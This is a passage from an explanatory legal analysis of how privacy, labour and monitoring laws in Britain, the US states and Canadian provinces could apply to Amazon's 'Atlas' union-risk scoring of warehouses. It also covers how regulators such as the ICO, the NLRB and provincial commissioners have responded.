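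Workers cannot enforce most of these rights in court. As Bonta and Lee explain, the CCPA lets people sue only over certain data breaches. Someone who thinks Amazon has broken another part of the Act can send the agency a complaint sworn under penalty of perjury. The agency must reply with what it has done or plans to do, and why, but it need not investigate. It can also open a case on its own initiative or after an anonymous tip, and a tip may suit a worker afraid of being identified.

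### New York and other states

New York has a narrower law, section 52-c of its Civil Rights Law. Since May 2022, it has required private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor telephone calls, emails or internet use. New staff must acknowledge the notice, and the employer must post it where staff can see it. The law covers workers at LDJ5 on Staten Island and at Rock Tavern.

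A worker's post on Voice of the Associate is arguably an electronic transmission that Amazon monitors, so the law may well apply to that part of Atlas. But it would not tell the worker much, because an employer can comply with a general statement that it may monitor any electronic communication at any time. The employer need not mention a union-risk model or give access to the results. The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. Amazon could afford these penalties, and could avoid them entirely by using a standard notice form.

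Most state privacy acts, including Oregon's and New Jersey's, exclude people acting in an employment context from their definition of a consumer. Under Oregon's act, a worker at SOR3 in Portland can ask Amazon what it knows about their shopping, but not what a manager wrote about their complaint over the women's restrooms. Legislators generally chose this exclusion to keep consumer rules separate from employment law, but few then wrote an equivalent act for workers.

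Two older statutes may be more useful than these modern ones. Michigan's Employee Right to Know Act of 1978 and Illinois's Personnel Record Review Act give workers access to their personnel files. They also forbid employers from keeping a record of an employee's "associations" or political activities without written permission. Amazon recorded a "Card Solicitation Attempt" for Pontiac, Michigan. If that record named a worker who had met Teamsters organisers at home, the worker could reasonably argue that Amazon had broken the Michigan act.

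Both acts make an exception for activity on the employer's premises or during working time that interferes with anyone's work. A conversation about union cards during a lunch break would not obviously interfere. Illinois also excepts activity that could reasonably be expected to harm the employer's business, and Amazon might argue that a strike qualifies. Legislators wrote both acts with paper files in mind, and no reported case applies either one to a system like Atlas. Neither act would help workers if the log contains only a site and a date.

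### Workplace AI bills

California came close to a more direct rule in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in employment decisions and barred them from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss someone. It would also have barred employers from using such systems to profile workers for exercising their legal rights, including the right to organise a union.

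Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He objected that its notice requirements were unfocused and would cover even harmless tools, and he cited the privacy agency's new regulations as a reason to wait. The first objection has some merit, since a bill that treats shift-planning software like a tool for predicting union support will produce many notices that nobody reads. The second is less convincing for Atlas, because the regulations cover profiling for union activity only through the general rules on personal information.

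McNerney introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026, but whether it became law is unconfirmed. Neither bill would clearly have covered Atlas. Amazon would argue that it profiles buildings, not workers, and that a labour score does not determine anything about anyone's employment. A legislature that wanted to cover union-risk scores for sites would have to mention them in the law.

Unlike California, Illinois has passed a law specifically on AI in employment. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline, and has barred uses that discriminate against protected groups. Union supporters are not one of those groups, so the law would help workers at DIL3 in Chicago only if Amazon used the software in a decision about them.

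### When federal labour law displaces state rules

A court could strike down an outright state ban on union-risk scoring. In *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), the US Supreme Court held that states generally may not regulate conduct that the National Labor Relations Act arguably protects or prohibits. The Act arguably prohibits spying on organisers, and union-risk scoring resembles such spying, so the ban could fail even if the National Labor Relations Board never brought a case.

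States also may not regulate what Congress meant to leave to unions and employers. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that stopped employers from using state money to oppose or support a union. In November 2025, Amazon used this kind of argument to persuade a federal judge to temporarily block a New York law that would have let the state's labour board take up private-sector disputes.

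General privacy laws are less likely to conflict with federal labour law, because their purpose is unrelated to unions. California requires Amazon to disclose a worker's union membership on request, just as it would their religion or ethnic origin, and a court would probably see little conflict there. The Michigan and Illinois acts also apply to associations of every kind. But if a worker complained under either act that Amazon had recorded their union card, Amazon could argue that the claim was really an unfair labour practice charge and belonged before the federal board. The outcome would depend on whether the worker relied more on the privacy breach itself or on its effect on organising.

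### Canada and the British Columbia test

Canada's federal privacy law for the private sector, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, protects employees' information only in federally regulated industries, which do not include ordinary warehouses. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec are the only provinces with general private-sector privacy acts that cover employees.

British Columbia's Personal Information Protection Act normally requires consent, but employers may collect and use employee information without it if this is reasonable for establishing, managing or ending the employment relationship and they tell the employee the purpose beforehand. Any information an organisation collects must also serve a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Act has no list of specially protected data, so information about union membership gets no automatic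 extra protection, but the privacy commissioner considers its sensitivity when deciding what is reasonable.

The commissioner gives employers some latitude. In 2012, the commissioner allowed Schindler, an elevator company, to use location and engine data from mechanics' vans to manage the mechanics' work. The commissioner considered how sensitive the data was, how much of it Schindler collected, whether using it was likely to be effective, and whether the company had a less intrusive option. No published decision appears to apply these factors to a prediction of union activity.

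Amazon could argue that managing a workforce requires it to plan for strikes, just as it plans for snow. That argument is fair for estimating how many replacement drivers or extra shifts a region may need, but weaker for identifying union supporters. The Act refers to the relationship between the employer and the individual employee, and the employer does not have to manage a worker's decision to join a union. The Labour Relations Code gives that choice to the worker, and a commissioner would likely take this into account.

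The prediction would probably fail the test if Amazon used identifiable workers' comments to work out who was organising at Delta. It would be more likely to pass if Amazon used the same comments only to find a warehouse's common complaints, provided it had told workers about this purpose. The labour score itself is probably not information about an identifiable person.

If the employment exception did not apply, Amazon would need workers' consent. Under the Act, consent can be implied where the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and the worker volunteers the information. It is hard to see how posting a complaint on Voice of the Associate could imply consent to its use in a union forecast.

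The Reddit posts raise a separate problem because British Columbia exempts information from certain public sources, such as directories and newspapers, but not social media. In 2021, Canadian privacy commissioners rejected the argument by Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, that it could freely collect photographs people had posted online. British Columbia's Supreme Court upheld the provincial commissioner's order against the company in 2024. Clearview's mass collection of faces was far more intrusive than reading complaints about break times, but the decision makes it difficult for Amazon to argue that a post is free to use because anyone can read it.

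### Alberta, Quebec and Ontario

Alberta's act has much the same employment exception as British Columbia's, including the need for a reasonable purpose and notice to current staff. For Atlas, the two acts may differ mainly in how they treat public posts. In 2025 an Alberta judge, also ruling on Clearview, found the province's definition of publicly available information too narrow to be consistent with freedom of expression. An employer in Alberta may therefore be freer to collect Reddit posts than one in British Columbia, though it would still need a reasonable purpose for using them.

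Quebec has the strictest rules of the four provinces. Since September 2023, an organisation that uses technology to identify, locate or profile someone has had to tell that person first. Profiling includes using personal information to assess a person's work performance, interests or behaviour, so a system that rated each worker's interest in a union would clearly count. If software alone makes a decision about someone, the organisation must tell them, explain the main factors on request and let them put their case to a member of staff. Quebec also treats information as sensitive if its context creates a high expectation of privacy, so the information on a union card could well qualify.

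These rules now have little practical effect on Amazon's warehouses. UNI Global's *Investors managing over US$ 2 trillion raise concerns over Amazon's Quebec exit* (2025) describes the company's decision to close all seven of its Quebec warehouses, which affected nearly 5,000 workers. Former staff can still ask for information Amazon has kept about them and could find out whether it held individual profiles, but a labour score for a closed building would be mostly of historical interest.

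Ontario has no general privacy act for private-sector employees. Its Employment Standards Act requires employers with at least 25 employees to have a written policy on electronic monitoring and to give workers a copy. The policy must state whether the employer monitors staff electronically and, if so, how and in what circumstances it does so, and the purposes for which it may use the information.

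If Amazon analyses posts on an internal board in Ontario, an accurate policy would probably have to say so. But the Act does not limit how an employer uses the information, and workers can complain to the province's labour ministry only about not receiving a copy of the policy. An Ontario employer could therefore comply fully with this rule by announcing that it monitors messages to forecast labour disputes. It might then face an unfair labour practice complaint, in which the policy would be useful evidence.

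### The rules compared

The table covers employees at an ordinary private warehouse. "Notice" means notice about data or monitoring. None of these laws requires an employer to announce a score that concerns only a building.

| Jurisdiction | Are workers covered? | Does union data have special protection? | Is notice due? | Who enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Yes, for union membership | Yes, at or before collection | Privacy agency and attorney general |
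| New York (monitoring law) | Yes, for calls, emails and internet use | No | Yes, on hiring | Attorney general |
| Oregon and New Jersey (privacy acts) | No | Not for workers | Not to workers | Attorney general, for consumers only |
| Michigan and Illinois (personnel records acts) | Yes | Yes, as a record of associations | No general duty | Courts, and in Illinois also the labour department |
| British Columbia | Yes | No separate category | Yes, with the purpose | Privacy commissioner |
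| Alberta | Yes | No separate category | Yes, with the purpose | Privacy commissioner |
| Quebec | Yes | Possibly, depending on context | Yes, including for profiling | Privacy commission |
| Ontario | Only by the duty to have a monitoring policy | No | Yes, through the policy | Labour ministry |

### The most revealing access request

A known union organiser at San Bernardino could probably learn the most from a data access request. Amazon's spreadsheet mentions "Internal Activists" there, so if the company recorded any names, the organiser's is likely to be among them. California's right of access covers information from January 2022 onward, which includes the year of the Atlas data, and applies to conclusions Amazon drew about the worker as well as facts it collected. Amazon would have 45 days to reply, or 90 with an extension.

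The organiser should ask for the same log entries and keyword labels that a worker in Coventry could request, as well as any inference about their interest in a union. Amazon could refuse to reveal how the model works if that is a trade secret. But Bonta and Lee distinguish a secret algorithm from what it produces about a person, and they think a business must do more than cite "proprietary information" when it refuses a request.

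Amazon might also object that the search would take disproportionate effort. The regulations accept this objection for some records, such as those that a business cannot readily search and keeps only for legal purposes. The objection would be hard to make for a log in which every event has a severity score and which feeds a ranking of warehouses.

Under British Columbia's act, a worker at Delta could ask how Amazon has used their information and to whom it has disclosed it. The answer could show whether a log entry reached the people who planned the hiring or the pay rises. Amazon could withhold details that would identify a co-worker who had informed on the worker, but if it refused to release the rest, the privacy commissioner could order it to do so. A reply from San Bernardino that named an organiser would show the Delta worker which record to ask for.

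## How regulators and governments have responded

No regulator, labour board or minister in Britain, the United States or Canada appears to have acted on Atlas. By early December 2026, no investigation, formal complaint or official comment had become public from the ICO, the NLRB, California's privacy agency or the federal and British Columbia privacy commissioners. The closest official action is a British government consultation on workplace monitoring, which ministers opened three months before Breese reported that Amazon had ranked British warehouses.

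This silence is only weak evidence that nothing is happening. Privacy regulators do not normally announce complaints when they receive them, and may say nothing until they have finished handling them. The NLRB lists new charges, but its entries often give only a legal category, such as coercive surveillance, so its website could already list a charge about Atlas without naming the model.

GMB has put what it calls urgent questions to Amazon, on a page that Novara Media links to. Amazon does not recognise the union and can ignore its questions, but would find it harder to ignore the Business and Trade Committee, which questioned its executives in December 2024 and could call them back to ask about Atlas. The committee could do this without suspecting a breach of the law, though Parliament rarely punishes a witness who refuses to hand over documents.

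### The British consultation

The government consulted from 8 July to 30 September 2026 on the ideas in its paper *Workplace monitoring technologies* (2026). Any new rules would apply in England, Wales and Scotland. Ministers have not committed to making any, and the paper describes "no intervention" as a legitimate outcome if the evidence shows no clear problem.

Evidence on how many employers monitor their workers is patchy. In a 2025 survey of managers, one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, compared with one in five employers in ICO research from 2023. These were different surveys, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. Other estimates of how many employers use monitoring technology range from 20 to 85 percent, partly because researchers counted different things.

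Atlas probably meets the paper's definition of monitoring technology, which covers digital tools that employers use to collect, track or analyse "information about workers and their activities". The information does not have to identify anyone. The government also gives forecasts and risk scores as examples of algorithmic management, meaning software that supports or replaces managers' work. However, it links that term to profiling, which in data protection law concerns individuals, so Amazon could argue that scoring a building is not algorithmic management.

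Ministers do not seem to have had union-risk scoring in mind. They asked employers and workers to choose from a list of purposes for monitoring, which included scheduling, security, performance evaluation and "other", but not predicting union activity.

The paper also proposes eight principles of good practice, one of which would help Amazon. On proportionality, the government suggests that an employer who wants to understand overall productivity trends should use aggregated or anonymised data instead of monitoring individuals. Amazon could say that a site score does this. The principles on purpose and transparency are less favourable to Amazon, because under them an employer should explain why it uses a tool and what data it collects.

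### How far each option would reach

The government asked for views on three options: a statutory code of practice with guidance (Option A), a legal duty to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives (Option B), and guidance alone (Option C).

Workers could not sue under a code alone, but employment tribunals would consider it in cases brought on other grounds, and could raise compensation by up to 25 percent if the employer had unreasonably ignored it. If a Coventry worker won £20,000 for a dismissal in which a labour score had played a part, Amazon's failure to explain the model could add up to £5,000. The paper's examples are unfair dismissal and discrimination, but the existing law on these increases also covers claims that an employer penalised someone for union activity. The code would not help workers who had suffered no loss, and would do little for those who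 never found out about the score.

Option B could reach Atlas, depending on what triggers the duty. The government asked about several possible triggers:

- The introduction of any new system would be the widest trigger. But Amazon was already using Atlas by 2024, so it might have to consult only if it changed the model significantly.
- A duty limited to high-risk systems, such as those that use continuous monitoring or sensitive data, might cover a log of named union supporters but leave out the building's score.
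- Use in decisions on pay, discipline or dismissal would count only if managers used Atlas for those decisions, and nothing published shows that they did.
- A request from workers would be the least useful trigger for a secret system, because people cannot ask to discuss something they have never heard of.

Even the widest version of Option B would not forbid union-risk scoring, because the basic proposal leaves the final decision to the employer. The government did ask whether employers should need agreement in some high-risk cases, and whether they should have to suspend a tool until they had consulted properly. A suspension requirement would matter most at a site like Coventry, because it would put pressure on Amazon to disclose how the model works before using it again.

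Tribunals would enforce the duty, and the paper mentions protective awards, which workers can receive when an employer fails to consult them about mass redundancies. The maximum is now 180 days' pay, which at £550 a week would be about £14,000 each, or roughly £42m for Coventry's 3,000 workers. Ministers would probably set a much lower limit for monitoring, since being scored is less serious than losing a job, but even a tenth of that sum would give Amazon a reason to disclose the system.

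Under Option C, an employer that wanted to keep a score secret could ignore the guidance. The government accepts that guidance might have little effect on the employers least interested in good practice.

### Unions, employers and the wait for a decision

The TUC welcomed the consultation and reminded the government of its promise on surveillance technology. Labour had promised negotiation "at a minimum" and said this would not override any existing collective agreement on surveillance. Only Option B meets that promise, because neither a code nor guidance would oblige an employer to negotiate.

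The Communication Workers Union, which represents postal and telecoms workers, strongly supports Option B. According to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026), the union would accept a code as a supplement but considers guidance alone inadequate. It wants employers to consult before they buy or deploy a system and to hand over their impact assessments. For Atlas, the impact assessment could be more useful than the consultation. The union also wants workers to have ownership interests in data about them, which would be difficult to apply to a score based on data from thousands of people.

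Retailers are more wary. *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation*, a note the British Retail Consortium sent its members at the launch, describes Option B as the "most burdensome" and says it is unclear when an employer would have to consult. That is a fair objection for software that changes every few weeks. But the consortium also concedes that guidance would give "rogue employers" little incentive to change. The note predates the consortium's formal response, so its position may have shifted. In July, the Confederation of British Industry was still collecting members' views to shape its response, through *Tell us how new workplace monitoring rules could affect your business* (2026).

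The BRC reports that ministers first planned to present the code as their lead proposal and then dropped any stated preference. At the end of October, CWU Eastern No5 Branch told members that the government had still not chosen, and that Option B might not survive business opposition. The headline of *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026), published on 3 December, suggests that it still has not. No government response to the consultation has come to light. Option B would also take longer than the other two options because it would need an Act of Parliament.

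### What the ICO could do now

The ICO can already demand documents, inspect an employer's systems and order the employer to stop using personal data unlawfully. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds a power to require people to attend interviews, which could help if managers know important facts about Atlas that are not in the documents.

The ICO has stopped workplace monitoring before. In February 2024, it ordered Serco Leisure and several related trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 staff at 38 leisure centres. Serco had not shown why it needed these methods when it could have used ID cards. The ICO did not fine the company, but the order ended the practice, which is what most critics of Atlas want. The case is only partly comparable, because a fingerprint clearly relates to one person, while Atlas scores whole warehouses.

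For the most serious breaches, the maximum fine is £17.5m or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amazon's turnover in 2024 was about $638bn, so the theoretical limit is over $25bn. The ICO's actual fines have been far smaller. It proposed to fine British Airways £183m over a data breach, but fined it £20m in 2020. The French regulator's fine over warehouse scanners, now €15m after Amazon's appeal, is a better guide to what the company might expect.

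Any worker can complain to the ICO, but it may expect them to try Amazon first, because since June 2026 organisations have had to run their own data protection complaints process and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. The ICO must look into a complaint to an appropriate extent, but in *Delo v Information Commissioner* (2023) the Court of Appeal held that it need not reach a conclusion on every one. It might therefore answer a single complaint about Atlas with only a short letter, though it would find a few hundred from Coventry, with copies of log entries, harder to disregard.

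The ICO has also had leadership trouble in 2026, and Parliament has legislated to replace the single commissioner with a board-led Information Commission. This doesn't reduce the regulator's legal powers, but it may make it slower to start a long inquiry into one of the world's largest companies, particularly on a novel question such as whether a site score uses personal data.

### The US Board and its orders against Amazon

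The National Labor Relations Board needs three of its five members to decide cases. It had too few from January 2025, when President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, until the Senate confirmed two new members that December. During that time its regional offices still investigated charges and its judges held hearings, but an employer that lost before a judge could appeal to a Board that was unable to rule. Another member, David Prouty, was due to finish his term on 27 August 2026. The Board needed a further appointment to keep three members after that date, and whether it has three now is unconfirmed.

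The Board has ruled against Amazon on more familiar issues. In 2026 it ordered the company to bargain with unions on Staten Island and in San Francisco, and Amazon has appealed. The Staten Island order came about four years after workers at JFK8 voted for a union, and a Board order has no force until a federal appeals court enforces it. A charge about an unfamiliar model would be unlikely to move faster than a plain refusal-to-bargain case, especially since the agency has withdrawn its own memo on algorithmic management.

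The bargaining orders could still help expose Atlas. An employer must give a recognised union the information it needs to bargain over working conditions, and in *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997) the Board held that hidden workplace cameras are a subject for bargaining. If the courts uphold the Staten Island order, the union could ask Amazon what it records about card signing and complaints at JFK8. Amazon would probably reply that a ranking of buildings is not a working condition and that its planning for labour disputes is confidential. The first argument would be weak if managers had logged workers by name.

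When the Board finds unlawful surveillance, it can order the employer to stop, post a notice of workers' rights, and restore lost jobs or pay. It cannot impose a fine, so a company that breaks the law for two years without costing anyone wages may pay nothing. The Board can ask a federal court for a temporary order while a case continues, but since *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) it has had to meet the same demanding test as anyone else.

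### New York's attempt to fill the gap

In September 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that let the state's Public Employment Relations Board take private-sector cases unless the National Labor Relations Board successfully asserted its own authority in court. The union at JFK8 complained to the state board about the dismissal of a union officer, and Amazon sued to stop the case.

Amazon argued that federal labour law leaves no room for a state board, and a federal judge temporarily blocked New York's law that November. The NLRB had already sued New York separately, and it later sued California over a similar statute. No final ruling on Amazon's suit has come to light. Amazon's argument is strong under the Supreme Court's *Garmon* decision, which limits what states may regulate. New York responds that Congress can't have meant to give workers a right that no working agency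 enforces, an argument that is stronger on fairness than on precedent.

Although the dispute is over one dismissal, its outcome also matters for Atlas. Federal law does not mention surveillance, but New York's labour relations statute makes it an unfair labour practice for an employer "to spy upon or keep under surveillance" workers' union activities, and separately forbids blacklists. Workers at LDJ5 could rely on that wording instead of having to argue from the general ban on interference. They would still have to show that a building's score, or the log behind it, amounts to surveillance of their activities.

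### Regulators in California and Canada

California's privacy agency can order a business to stop a practice and fine it up to $2,663 for each violation, or $7,988 if intentional. In September 2025 it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35m, partly because the company had not told job applicants about their privacy rights. A case over a missing notice about Atlas would be similar and fairly simple, but showing that Amazon used survey answers for an incompatible purpose would take much more work.

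The British Columbia privacy commissioner can investigate on a complaint or independently, and can order an organisation to stop collecting information or destroy what it has collected. The commissioner cannot impose fines, but a court can fine an organisation up to C$100,000 for an offence such as disobeying an order, which is a small sum for Amazon. Once an order is final, a worker can also sue for actual harm caused by the breach. The federal commissioner is unlikely to have a role, since federal privacy law does not cover employees in ordinary warehouses.

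The province's labour board has more powerful remedies, as its certification of Unifor at Delta shows. It can also call witnesses and require documents.

### Who can start a case, and what it could achieve

| Route | Who can start it | What Amazon could have to disclose | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | A worker by complaint, or the ICO itself | Documents, systems and the impact assessment | Order to stop using personal data; fine |
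| British courts (data protection) | A worker | The worker's own data and documents relevant to the claim | Order to comply; compensation |
| British employment tribunal | A worker | Documents relevant to the claim | Declaration; compensation |
| US National Labor Relations Board | Anyone who files a charge | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Order to stop; notice to staff; lost pay |
| British Columbia labour board | A union or worker | Relevant documents and testimony | Order to stop; certification in serious cases |
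| British Columbia privacy commissioner | A worker, or the commissioner | Records about the use of workers' information | Order to stop or destroy data |
| California privacy agency | Anyone by complaint, or the agency itself | Records and any risk assessment | Order to stop; fine |

Most of these routes could stop only part of Atlas. If the ICO barred Amazon from analysing identifiable workers' posts, the company could still score the Coventry building, perhaps less accurately, on its temperature, the local minimum wage and its distance from another organised site. A labour board could order Amazon to stop scoring any site in the board's jurisdiction, but only after finding that the scoring itself interfered with organising.

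Compensation would do less to change Amazon's behaviour. A British worker can claim for distress caused by a data protection breach, but in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) the Supreme Court refused to let one person claim a standard sum for millions of others without proof of what each had suffered. GMB therefore could not claim the same modest award for 3,000 people without such proof. Blacklisting claims are more valuable, because a tribunal that upholds one must normally award at least £5,000. Claims by twenty workers named in a log could therefore cost Amazon £100,000, which is probably less than it would spend on lawyers.

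Unions' power to bring cases varies by country. Unifor can file a labour complaint in its own name in British Columbia, and an American union can file a charge with the NLRB. In Britain, GMB can fund and organise claims, but the worker usually has to be the claimant. Data protection law lets some non-profit bodies act for people who authorise them, provided the bodies are active in the field. Foxglove might meet that test more easily than a general trade union. Britain chose not to let such bodies sue without a named person's authority, so a worker at Coventry or Sutton Coldfield would have to put their name to a complaint against their own employer. The ICO and its Canadian and Californian counterparts can spare workers that risk by opening an inquiry themselves.
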